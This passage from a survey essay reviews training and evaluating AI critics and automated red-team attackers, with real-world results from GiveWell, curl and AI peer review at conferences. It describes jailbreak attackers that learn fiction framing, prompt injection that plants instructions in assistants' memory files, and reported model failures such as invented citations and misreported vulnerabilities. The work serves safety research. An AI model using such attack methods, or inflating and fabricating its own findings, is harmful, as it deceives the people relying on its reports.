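4. They train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.
5. When someone uses the critic, a search generates 28 candidate critiques and selects one.

Planting bugs gives the raters something definite to check. They agreed with each other more when they knew of a specific bug. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both planted and natural bugs.

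The search controls how many problems the critic reports. CriticGPT has to quote a passage of code before commenting on it. The search makes it start a new quotation, generates four continuations, keeps the best two and repeats. It then selects the critique with the highest value of

reward model's score + *w* × number of quoted passages

where *w* is a bonus for length. Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.4. If *w* is 0.1, the short critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9. If *w* is 0.3, the long one wins by 1.9 to 1.6. Users can therefore choose between more thorough critiques and fewer invented bugs without retraining the model.

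OpenAI compared CriticGPT with contractors it paid to review code. The contractors reported a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs. Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, and preferred CriticGPT's 63% of the time on naturally occurring ones. The researchers think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and expect that some people could still beat the model.

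CriticGPT invented bugs and made trivial complaints less often than ChatGPT but much more often than people did. The researchers therefore also had contractors edit its critiques. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added them. The edited critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs. Raters preferred them to critiques by unaided people 60% of the time, no better than the 63% for CriticGPT alone. The contractors seem to have helped mainly by removing bad comments.

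In one experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, and comments from an early version of the critic didn't help them significantly. The researchers had generated many solutions to find wrong ones that people couldn't easily recognise as wrong, and a single critique didn't spot the bugs either. This is discouraging because people most need a critic for flaws they can't see themselves.

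### Rewarding criticism that leads to a repair

In mathematics, a program can check a final answer without human raters. In *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a model called the actor answers a problem, a critic comments on the answer, and the actor revises it. The obvious reward scheme gives the critic one point if the revised answer is right.

This reward made the critic too cautious. It seldom led the actor to abandon a right answer, but it didn't get much better at helping the actor fix wrong ones. A different reward, which gave one point for fixing a wrong answer and only 0.2 for keeping a right one, made the critic too aggressive, and the actor abandoned more right answers.

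Xi and colleagues therefore split the training in two. The critic first earned rewards only for judging correctly whether the original answer was right. It then earned rewards for successful repairs, plus a smaller reward for correct judgements so that it wouldn't lose that ability. These are the results for a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a standard set of mathematics problems:

| Critic | Answers correct after revision | Critic's judgements correct |
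|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – |
| Trained to imitate example critiques | 51.8% | 67.6% |
| Rewarded only for repairs (a method called CTRL) | 53.9% | 71.4% |
| Trained in two stages | 58.4% | 85.2% |

The two-stage critic's judgements were almost 14 points more accurate than those of the critic rewarded only for repairs, but the final answers improved by less than 5 points, so recognizing that an answer is wrong often isn't enough to get it fixed.

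*RefCritic* (2025) also rewards both correct judgements and useful feedback, and it too found that imitation was not enough. *ReCrit* (2026) bases its reward on how an answer changes after criticism, and treats a change from right to wrong as sycophancy. A reward like this might discourage a critic from breaking working programs, as GPT-5.5 did with some of Claude's.

### Penalising invented flaws

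A proof often has no final answer to check. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians scored model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The researchers then trained a critic, which they call a verifier, to list a proof's flaws and predict its score. If the mathematicians' score is *s* and the verifier's is *s*′, the verifier earns

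R_score = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

This reward ignores the listed flaws. Suppose a proof deserves a score of 0 because its third step is wrong. A verifier that predicts 0 but blames the second step, which is correct, still earns the full point.

Shao and colleagues fixed this with a second model, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported flaws exist and justify the predicted score. It learned from mathematicians' ratings of the verifier's reports. The verifier's reward became

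R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

where R_format is 1 if the report has the required layout, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating. Because the terms are multiplied, the verifier that blames the wrong step now earns 1 × 1 × 0 = 0.

The average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the predicted scores. But the meta-verifier gave these ratings, so part of the increase could come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts. Ratings by mathematicians before and after training would have been more convincing.

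Some independent evidence suggests that the verifier is useful. The researchers used it to train a model that writes proofs, and mathematicians confirmed that this model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On problems it didn't fully solve, it usually identified the real flaws in its own proofs.

However, the reward does little to encourage the verifier to list every flaw. One fatal error is enough to justify a score of 0, so a verifier that finds it and misses three others could still receive the full reward. This is fine for grading but less suitable for adversarial criticism.

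The way Shao and colleagues labelled later training data could also preserve the verifier's blind spots, the kinds of flaw it almost never finds. In the last two rounds of training, models replaced the human scorers. The verifier examined each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked any flaws it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed none, the proof counted as perfect. If the verifier always missed a kind of flaw, it would therefore be trained to treat proofs with that flaw as correct. The researchers found that these automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they gave no figures.

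### Why a successful attacker repeats one trick

The other way to train a critic is to have it attack a target and reward it when the target fails. One of Perez and colleagues' attackers, trained this way in 2022, used the same word in most of its questions. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, uses a common training method that shows how this can happen. The attacker writes 16 attacks with the same goal, and each one receives an advantage of

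A = (r − r̄) / σ

Here r is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of r over the 16 attacks. Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attacks succeed. Each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If three of the successes use the same trick, that trick gets three times as much reinforcement as the one used in the fourth, so it will probably be more common in the next batch. A success with a new trick gets no more reward than a success that repeats an old one. And if all 16 attacks succeed, every advantage is zero, so nothing pushes the attacker to try something else.

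Tava trained an open attacker model three times against a smaller model that was learning to resist it. After 24 updates, attacks with the same goal were only 61–63% as varied as at the start, while the success rate on the first attempt had risen from 0–4% to 58–85%. The share of successful attacks that presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical rose from 14% early in training to 63% near the end.

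The loss of variety may be somewhat smaller than this. The attacks grew longer, and longer texts tend to score as more alike on Tava's measure. Among attacks of similar length, 68% to 72% of the original variety remained. Tava also decided when to stop training after seeing intermediate results, which could exaggerate the loss. In two of the three runs, variety increased at first, so a shorter experiment might not have shown the loss.

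Training the target to resist the attack used most often might force the attacker to find others. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), updating the target delayed the narrowing of the attacker's range of attacks, but by the 24th iteration the range was no wider than when the target was not updated.

### Rewarding new attacks

A simple remedy is to pay the attacker for novelty as well as success:

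reward = S + λN

S is the attack's success rate, N measures how much the attack differs from earlier ones, and λ is the weight on novelty. The example below compares three hypothetical attacks. The last column multiplies success by novelty instead of adding them.

| Attack | S | N | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | S × N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar trick | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.09 |
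| New trick | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 0.40 |
| New nonsense | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.00 |

If λ is 0.5 or less, repeating the familiar trick gets the attacker the highest reward. If λ is 3, writing nonsense does. The new trick gets the highest reward only at values in between, and the right range depends on the success rates, which change during training. Multiplication avoids part of this problem because a useless attack gets no reward, however new it is.

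In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) first had a model list many goals, each with its own question for judging success. The attacker then made several attempts at each goal. It could see its earlier attempts and received a higher reward if a new one differed from them. To reward new methods rather than new topics, the researchers removed the part of each attack's numerical representation that reflected its goal and compared what was left, which they call its style. They also penalised length, because an attacker can make its attacks look different by adding arbitrary text.

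They compared this with two earlier methods. Perez and colleagues rewarded only success, while the "curiosity" method of Hong and colleagues (2024) added reward terms that penalise similarity to earlier attacks. Each attacker tried to get unsafe replies from GPT-4 Turbo. Higher diversity scores mean more varied attacks.

| Attacker | Success | Diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
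| Rewarded for success alone | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity method | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| OpenAI, trained on single attempts | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| OpenAI, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| OpenAI, several attempts, rewarded for style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The full method recovered much of the variety that training for success removes, but it lowered the success rate by 17 points. The comparison with the curiosity method is less reliable, because that method's success rate varied enormously across its three training runs.

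The attacks may also be less varied than their diversity scores imply. The researchers read some of them and thought the curiosity method's attacks looked fairly uniform despite their higher score. OpenAI's own attackers mostly didn't pursue their assigned goals. They succeeded only 15% of the time when trained on single attempts and 3% when trained on several, judged by the question written for each goal. They had mainly learned to provoke any reply that a general moderation classifier would flag.

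A second task was to hide instructions in web pages and other material that a model reads. Training on several attempts didn't clearly improve the average diversity of these attacks, but they did become more varied over successive attempts.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) also tested a reward for diversity. In some training runs, the attacker became more varied and more successful on new goals, but others collapsed and produced very poor attackers. Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 method, instead searches across kinds of variety that people chose beforehand.

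### From planted flaws to natural ones

The gains from training on planted flaws carry over only partly to natural ones. McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT, without its search, had higher precision and recall on natural bugs than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. But it could be less thorough than the full version of ChatGPT, and its training had taught it to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Adding the search made CriticGPT more thorough than ChatGPT on natural bugs too.

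The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of the answers first rated flawless. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, and some critiques may have persuaded raters of problems that weren't there. Still, the result suggests that some of what CriticGPT learned from code applies to other kinds of answers.

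McAleese and colleagues hoped that models could eventually plant more realistic bugs than people do. Later attempts show this is difficult. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), a model given simple instructions mostly planted superficial bugs that changed a single line. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026), models rewarded for making programs fail their tests could drift towards unrealistic bugs, so the researchers tied the training to a set of reference bugs. Both projects trained models to repair code, but a critic trained on unrealistic bugs would probably also struggle with real ones.

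The mathematics critics mostly avoid this problem because they learn from mistakes that models make by themselves, but they depend on known answers or expert scores, which are harder to get for a research paper or a safety argument. Even within mathematics, their gains vary. Xi and colleagues tested their 7B critic on two held-out sets of problems. On the easier set, it raised the actor's accuracy from 80.3% to 89.7%, while a critic rewarded only for repairs raised it to 85.1%. On the harder set, it raised accuracy from 19.4% to 21.4%, and the other critic raised it to 21.1%.

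### From one target to another

Padmakumar and colleagues tested whether an attacker's skill carries over to new goals and targets. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to each attack one of three models, then tested the copies against Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma 3 12B. Beutel and colleagues had started from a model without safety training because a safety-trained model might refuse to attack. Qwen3-8B had been through safety training but still became an effective attacker.

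The attacker that did best in validation succeeded 85% of the time on goals it had trained on, compared with 34% for the untrained model. On new goals, it succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the untrained model. An attacker trained against Qwen3-8B succeeded 38% of the time on the new goals.

Most of the improvement therefore seems specific to the training goals, though the results exaggerate how specific it is. A model judged success on the training goals, but fixed programs judged success on the new goals and could miss unusual successes. The software that wrote the attackers' instructions also changed some new goals so much that no attacker ever succeeded at them. But success on other new goals peaked early in training and then fell, which suggests that the attackers were adapting too closely to their training goals.

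On the training goals, attackers trained against other models transferred less well to Gemma than to Qwen3-8B. Perhaps Qwen3-8B was easier to attack because the attackers were copies of it. The pattern didn't hold on the new goals, so it's unclear how much of an attacker's skill is specific to its target.

A critic that writes comments may also adapt to its reader. In Xi and colleagues' main experiments, the critic and the actor came from the same base model, and the actor had been trained to follow critiques. Their results on new problems don't show whether the same comments would help a different model or a person.

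## How much of what model critics report is worth acting on?

Experiments with planted flaws score a critic by how many it finds, but an organisation using a critic on live work doesn't know which flaws exist and mainly cares whether the reports are worth the time spent reading them. At two organisations that have published their results, the charity evaluator GiveWell and the software project curl, about 10% to 30% of reports met the organisation's own standard for usefulness. Many of the others were correct but unimportant, or already known.

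### GiveWell's trial

GiveWell directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year to health programmes that it judges highly cost-effective. From May to September 2025, it had models criticise its research in six areas (GiveWell, *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research*, 2025).

In the first stage, ChatGPT 5 Pro searched the academic literature and wrote an overview of 15 to 20 pages. In the second, a model received this overview, GiveWell's published report and some internal documents. Its instructions were to list 20 to 30 possible critiques without filtering, check whether the report already dealt with each one, estimate how much each could change the programme's cost-effectiveness, and keep the best 15. GiveWell's researchers then reviewed the list. They tried models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for the second stage and found ChatGPT 5 Pro the most consistently useful.

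About 15% of the critiques were useful. The rest seemed unlikely to affect GiveWell's conclusions or misunderstood its work. This table counts the critiques that the researchers thought worth investigating:

| Area | Critiques (approximate) | Worth investigating | New to GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water chlorination | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Treatment of acute malnutrition | 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Syphilis screening and treatment | 15 | 3 | 2 |
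| Malaria vaccines | 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Seasonal malaria drugs for children | three runs, total not given | 3 | 0 |
| Insecticide-treated bed nets | 15 | 3 | 1 |

Only six of the 17 were new. One concerned malnutrition programmes, which measure children's weight at admission and discharge. Weight fluctuates, and children enter a programme when they are lightest, so some would have gained weight without treatment. GiveWell agreed that this probably inflates its estimate of the programmes' effect.

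The other 11 were problems that GiveWell had already identified but left out of the documents it gave the model. They show that the model can find real problems, if it wasn't repeating something GiveWell had published elsewhere. When a reader raised this possibility, GiveWell replied that its public writings on those topics didn't mention the problems either. For the seasonal malaria drugs, a separate GiveWell team was spending several weeks looking for weaknesses by hand, and the model raised some of the same concerns about monitoring.

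Some of the valid concerns came with invented evidence. In one critique, the model argued that free chlorine dispensers might make local officials less keen to invest in piped water, and cited focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that never took place. GiveWell still thought the concern plausible and plans to ask officials about it, so discarding every critique with a false citation would have lost a useful one. The model also gave figures for how much some problems could reduce cost-effectiveness, such as 15–25%, without any sound basis for them.

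The model added little on bed nets, one of the programmes GiveWell has studied most, but was more helpful on syphilis, where it pointed to studies that the researchers hadn't read. GiveWell also found it less useful for malaria vaccines, which are too new to have much published literature. This kind of critic therefore seems most useful on subjects that other people have studied thoroughly but the organisation has not.

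### What a useful critique costs

Each area took about 75 minutes of staff time, 15 to prepare the documents and run the prompts and 60 to review the output. If 15% of an area's 15 critiques are useful, staff spend about 33 minutes on each useful one. GiveWell's informal impression in December 2025 was that newer models had raised the useful share to around 30%, which would halve the time to about 17 minutes. It hadn't repeated the test systematically, so the 17-minute figure is little more than a guess.

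Each useful critique takes longer to get if only new ones count. In the five areas other than seasonal malaria drugs, the models produced about 85 critiques, of which six (7%) were new and worth investigating. At 75 minutes per area, that is 375 minutes in total, or about an hour for each of the six. This doesn't include time spent developing the prompts or investigating the critiques.

An hour is little time to spend if the critique improves a decision about a large grant, and GiveWell has directed more than $380 million to bed nets alone. But GiveWell doesn't expect this work to lead to major changes in its grants, so most of the benefit may come from small corrections. The reader who had asked about GiveWell's public writings also asked whether researchers would have learned more by spending the same time on the literature. GiveWell hadn't rigorously compared the two, but thought the model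 was worth using only in areas its researchers hadn't already studied a lot.

### Was the model or the procedure at fault?

One reader blamed GiveWell's procedure and built another, which *GiveWell’s AI red-teaming limitations aren’t a model problem* (2026) describes. The new procedure divides the work among several agents (copies of a model with separate tasks). One agent splits the subject into narrow questions, and others investigate one question each, with a note on what GiveWell already accounts for. Another agent checks every citation, and another runs GiveWell's cost-effectiveness spreadsheet to see how much a critique would change the result. Two more agents argue over the critiques that remain, and a final one writes the report.

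On water chlorination, 28 of 31 critiques passed these checks, at a cost of about $30. The reply compares this 90% with GiveWell's 15–30%, but GiveWell's figure is the share of critiques its researchers judged useful. The 90% is the share that passed the system's own filters, which the reply acknowledges may be too lax. The reply classes seven findings as both new and at least moderately important. That would be 23% of the 31 critiques, which is within GiveWell's range, but GiveWell's researchers hadn't confirmed those findings.

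The two systems also differed in more than procedure. GiveWell's results came from GPT, while a commenter understood the new system to use Claude. The new system could also read the critiques from GiveWell's model, which already included one of the new system's four most important findings, that the parasite *Cryptosporidium* survives chlorination. The reply reports that the new system invented no citations, which would be a real improvement if an outsider confirmed it.

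GiveWell had suspected that a more complex system would add little. It later said that a multi-agent system it had built performed better than its original method, though it gave no figures. The original procedure therefore probably limited the results. The model mattered too, since GiveWell thought that newer models had raised the share of critiques that were useful, even with the same procedure.

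A test at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence gives better evidence that procedure matters. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, planted 783 errors in published papers. A system that checked for different kinds of problem in separate stages, and could run code and search the web, caught 63.9% of them, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt. They did not measure false alarms. The system also lost some real findings in its final step. The stage that examined a paper's significance caught 53.2% of the errors of that kind, but the finished reviews mentioned only 44.8%.

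### Model reviews at conferences

AAAI used this system on all 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 conference. Each paper received at least two human reviews and one clearly labelled model review, which gave no score or recommendation. The system produced all the model reviews in less than a day for under $1 a paper.

In a survey that drew 5,834 responses, 53.9% of those about model reviews called the review useful and 20.2% disagreed. Respondents rated model reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, especially spotting technical errors. They rated model reviews worse for dwelling on minor issues and for containing technical errors. The most common complaint in written comments was poor judgement of a paper's novelty and importance. People chose whether to respond, so those with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

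Far fewer people changed their minds because of a model review. Reviewers and the senior researchers who oversee them reported in only 13.8% of responses that it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and in 55.6% that it had not. A review could help the authors fix a mistake without changing anyone's opinion of the paper, so 13.8% isn't the share of criticisms worth acting on. But it suggests people can find a critique useful even when it doesn't affect the decision.

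In a randomised trial at ICML 2026, the rules on using models also had almost no effect on acceptance rates or scores. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, compared reviewers who could not use language models with reviewers who could use them to understand papers and polish their writing. Reviews were 5.5–7% longer when models were allowed. The trial provides little evidence about model critics, because both groups were forbidden to ask a model for a paper's weaknesses. Many reviewers also admitted breaking the rules, including 22.5% of those who weren't supposed to use a model at all.

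Kim and colleagues also describe an earlier trial, at ICLR 2025, in which a model commented on the reviews instead of the papers. Of the reviewers who received this feedback, 27% revised their reviews, and people who didn't know which reviews had been revised found the new versions more informative. Such comments are easy to act on because the reviewer only has to edit a short text, whereas a criticism of a paper may require months of new experiments.

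### What models and people criticise

*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger et al., 2026) compared GPT-5's reviews with human reviews of 50 ICLR submissions and 31 *Nature Communications* papers. GPT-5 raised a median of 36 concerns per review, compared with 11 for human reviewers. On the ICLR papers, GPT-5 covered 52% of the weaknesses raised by the human reviewers, while a single human reviewer covered 27% of those raised by the others. When the researchers compared equal numbers of concerns, GPT-5 did about as well as a person, so its advantage came mainly from raising more concerns.

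GPT-5 did raise serious problems, however, covering 46% of the human concerns classed as essential, 34% of those classed as recommended and 12% of the minor ones. A model assigned these classes, and nobody checked whether the concerns that only GPT-5 raised were valid.

Addressing the models' concerns also tended to take more work. Every weakness GPT-5 raised came with a proposed action, compared with 69% of those raised by people. The models more often suggested extra experiments or analyses, while people more often asked for clearer wording. An author could spend weeks on a suggested experiment whose only justification is that more evidence is nearly always better.

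*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with human reviewers on 898 conference papers. Nearly all the models devoted a smaller share of their criticism to clarity than the human reviewers did, and for several the gap was about 15 to 20 percentage points. Many devoted a larger share to reproducibility, meaning whether the paper gives enough detail to repeat the work. The prompt listed reproducibility as one of six headings, which may have encouraged this.

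Newer models also draw many of their criticisms from the appendix. Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026), in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, asked four models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, for ordinary conference reviews, then asked the same model which section each weakness concerned. On papers submitted to ICLR 2027, 62.0% of the weaknesses drew at least partly on the appendix. The figure was below 30% for GPT-5, released in 2025, and 8.4% for human reviews from 2020 to 2023, written before models were likely to have much influence.

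Only 14% of the weaknesses the models reported rested on the appendix alone. For many of the others, the models compared the appendix with the main text and found, for example, an equation that didn't match the settings listed in the appendix. Such a mismatch can be serious. The comparison with human reviewers is also imperfect because the papers came from different years, and the papers the models reviewed had appendices of at least 15 pages, while the minimum for the human reviewers' papers was 10.

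Still, the choice of papers alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Models almost never criticised the opening pages, where authors explain the problem and why it matters, while people often did. People also complained when authors moved essential material to the appendix, but models rarely mentioned this. These differences fit the complaint from AAAI that models judge importance poorly, and Nguyen and colleagues' finding that people wrote most of the comments about a paper as a whole.

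Ghosh and colleagues did not check whether the criticisms were correct or useful. They suggest that models weigh every line about equally, and that appendices contain more to criticize because they are long, detailed and less polished. This makes a model useful as a second check on parts that people skip. But a reviewer who sees ten criticisms could wrongly conclude that the paper is weak, even if none of them affects the main result.

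In the human reviews for ICLR 2027, written in 2026, 27.6% of the weaknesses reviewers listed concerned the appendix, up from 6.1% two years before. Ghosh and colleagues think reviewers are copying criticisms from models. The timing is consistent with this, but they acknowledge that it doesn't prove the cause.

### From worthless reports to too many good ones

The quality of reports can change quickly, as it did for the curl project. In May 2025, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, complained that the project had not seen a single valid security report made with AI help, according to a statement preserved on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. Stenberg began banning anyone who sent in what he called AI slop. Later that year, a skilled researcher using AI scanners found real bugs in curl, according to Willison. But the junk kept coming, and on 1 February 2026 the project stopped paying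 rewards for reported vulnerabilities.

The reports were much better from March. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, writes that slop was no longer a problem, although almost every report now involved AI. About 15–16% of reports described confirmed vulnerabilities. Better models may not explain all of the improvement, since the end of the rewards may have discouraged people who sent junk hoping to be paid.

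Good reports created a different problem, because they took so much time to handle. By May, curl was receiving more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. For each one, Stenberg has to verify the claim and judge its importance. If the vulnerability is real, he also has to write a fix, work out when the flaw first appeared, write a public notice and correspond with the person who reported it. A valid report of a small flaw therefore takes longer to handle than a false alarm. Stenberg was already working about 50 hours a week and began working more. The project refused all vulnerability reports during July 2026, except from customers with paid support.

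He sees some value in the reports. Before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview examined curl, other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities. The Mythos Preview report listed five vulnerabilities as "confirmed". After several hours of review, the maintainers accepted one as a vulnerability and rated it low severity. Of the rest, one was an ordinary bug and three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained.

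### Correct and important are different

The clearest evidence of how much is worth acting on comes from the 45 reports that Anthropic's scanning service sent curl in November 2026. Of these, 91% identified real bugs but only 11% identified vulnerabilities, so the service's precision depends on which of the two counts as a correct report.

Stenberg thinks the reports are high in quality but label bugs as vulnerabilities far too often. Of the 45, 80% were "just a bug", compared with about 43% of the reports curl had received earlier in the year. Part of the difference comes from curl's stricter definition of a vulnerability. Most of the bugs were also theoretical. When a user reports a bug, at least one person has run into it, but models tend to find problems that no user has encountered.

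He also complains that the reports were far too long, even when the issue was simple, so even a correct one takes a long time to read. Some suggested fixes were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to write the fix. One report had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described.

A project can cope with unimportant reports by spending less effort on them. Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to submit low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities to its public issue tracker, where anyone can help, and has kept only the more serious ones private. Stenberg is also considering leaving Anthropic's scanning programme if the findings stay this trivial.

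### When real flaws are rare

A critic can find nearly every flaw and still be useless to someone with limited time. Suppose it reviews 1,000 documents and flags 90% of the flawed ones and 10% of the sound ones, and a person needs an hour to check each flag. Its usefulness depends heavily on how many documents are flawed:

| Flawed documents in 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision | Hours per real flaw |
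|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 80 | 69% | 1.4 |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% | 3.1 |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% | 12 |

The critic is equally good in every row, but the last row has so many sound documents that false alarms far outnumber the real findings. This may partly explain why GiveWell's critic did poorly on bed nets, where years of work had left few unknown problems to find. Stenberg similarly expects bugs in curl to get harder to find as the project fixes the easy ones.

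If the person has only 20 hours, they can check 20 of the 108 flags in the last row and would find fewer than two of the ten flaws on average. Raising the critic's recall from 90% to 100% would hardly change that number. Halving its false alarms would raise it to about three.

Sorting the flags by importance would help more if the critic could do it reliably. GiveWell found that its models were no help in filtering their own results, and in Dong's and Song's experiments, the critics' severity ratings only weakly predicted which reports were correct. For now, a person usually has to do the sorting. Whether 12 hours is too long to spend on one flaw depends on how much harm the flaw could do. That time would be worth spending on a bug that lets an attacker take over a server, but not on a missing confidence interval in an appendix.

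## How is coverage of an attack surface measured against a list?

The usual way to find which parts of a system a critic never attacked is to list the ways the system could fail, divide the list into cells, and count the cells the critic has reached. Sorting the critic's reports by importance doesn't show which parts it missed.

Each cell normally combines two or three headings, such as the component under attack, the technique and the harm. Take an office assistant with three components (email, calendar, shared files), two techniques (a false claim of authority, disguised text) and two harms (leaked data, deleted files). It has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 cells, and the formula is simply

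coverage = cells reached / cells on the list

### What counts as reaching a cell

Suppose the critic tries attacks in nine of the 12 cells. A model that judges the transcripts reports a success in six of those cells, and the assistant's own records confirm a success in four of the six. Coverage is 75% if a cell counts once the critic has tried it, 50% if it needs a reported success, and 33% if it needs a confirmed one. The 75% describes how widely the critic searched. The two lower figures also depend on how weak the assistant is, so a low one may mean that the assistant resists attacks well.

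*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attacks AI agents by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. The system maps each combination of harm, method and location as confirmed, partly successful, failed or untested. The researchers record where a failed attempt stalled, which shows where to test further, rather than treating the failure as proof of security.

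Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use a simpler score with six categories of failure, including data leaks, misuse of tools and deliberate underperformance:

C = (1/k) Σⱼ 1[maxₚ Vⱼ(p) > τⱼ]

Here k is the number of categories, Vⱼ(p) is a detector's score for category j after attack p, and τⱼ is a threshold. The bracket equals 1 if any attack passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. Their system found 47 validated vulnerabilities in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, covering all six categories. The full score alone is not very informative, since one vulnerability in each category would have been enough to earn it.

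False alarms also matter more when one successful attack is enough to count a category as covered. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, 100 failed attacks in a category have a 63% chance of producing at least one false flag. Checking each success separately, as Wei and colleagues did for their 47 successes, guards against this.

### Large cells and small ones

Measured coverage depends heavily on how finely the list is divided. In *AutoRedClaw*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) attacked personal assistants that keep instructions and memories in files between tasks. They crossed nine categories of harm with 12 attack strategies, giving 108 cells, and ran two kinds of test. An "inject" test tries to get the assistant to save hostile instructions in its own files. A "trigger" test starts with those instructions already in the files and checks whether the assistant acts on them.

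Within its first 500 successes, AutoRedClaw had reached more than 95 of the 108 cells (roughly 88%) in trigger tests and more than 65 (roughly 60%) in inject tests. By then it had covered all nine harms and all 12 strategies, so counting harms and strategies separately would have shown full coverage. As few as 12 successes, one per strategy, could give the same result while leaving 96 of the 108 cells empty.

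A finer grid lowers the measured coverage. Li and colleagues also recorded the kind of test and which of five file types it involved. Crossing these with the other categories gives 1,080 cells, so 500 successes would fill only 46% of them even if each fell in a different cell.

These are confirmed successes. Each case had to name a file or application record that would show whether the attack had worked. The system rejected cases where the assistant would never have seen the hostile text or where the harm was present before the assistant acted. It then ran the remaining attacks and kept only the cases that succeeded. After 1,500 generated samples, 46.1% of trigger cases had succeeded but only 20.1% of inject cases. An empty cell in the inject tests may therefore mean that the assistant resisted or that the system had made few attempts.

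Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, applied a grid to public benchmarks instead of a single attacker. They used a model to extract attacks from 932 papers and organised them into 507 types. Their grid has four targets (producing harmful text, hijacking tools, stealing information and disrupting the service) and six techniques. They then marked the cells tested by three leading benchmarks, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. The same marks give very different percentages:

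| What counts as one item | Reached | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A technique | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| A target | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| A target combined with a technique | 6 of 24 | 25% |
| The same, without partly tested cells | 4 of 24 | 17% |
| A type of attack in any reached cell | 409 of 507 | about 80% |

Three more benchmarks added no new cells. None of the six tested service disruption, although one published attack of that kind made models generate up to 46 times as much text while reasoning.

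Iyer and colleagues prefer the 25% to the 80%, because the number of known attack types in a cell depends more on how much researchers have studied it than on how dangerous it is. This objection is fair, but the 25% also depends on a judgement that all 24 cells matter equally. A company whose model has no tools, for example, has little reason to worry about the cells that cover tool hijacking.

They also claim that dividing the grid more finely could only lower the percentage, which isn't true in general. Suppose they split harmful text into three rows, such as violence, fraud and sexual content, and HarmBench tested all three with the same four techniques. Coverage would rise to 14 of 36 cells, or 39%. Someone who wanted a high score could divide the list finely where the critic is strong and coarsely where it is weak. The gap in service disruption is real, though, because no such regrouping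 would fill that row.

Putting an attack in the right cell also takes judgement. Two people agreed on the cell for 86.1% of a sample of attacks, and two models agreed for 80.5% of another sample. A difference of one or two cells between critics may therefore come from how their attacks were sorted.

### Using the grid to guide the search

Li and colleagues say that an unguided generator tends to concentrate on a few familiar pairings of harm and strategy. One remedy is to require attacks for every pairing.

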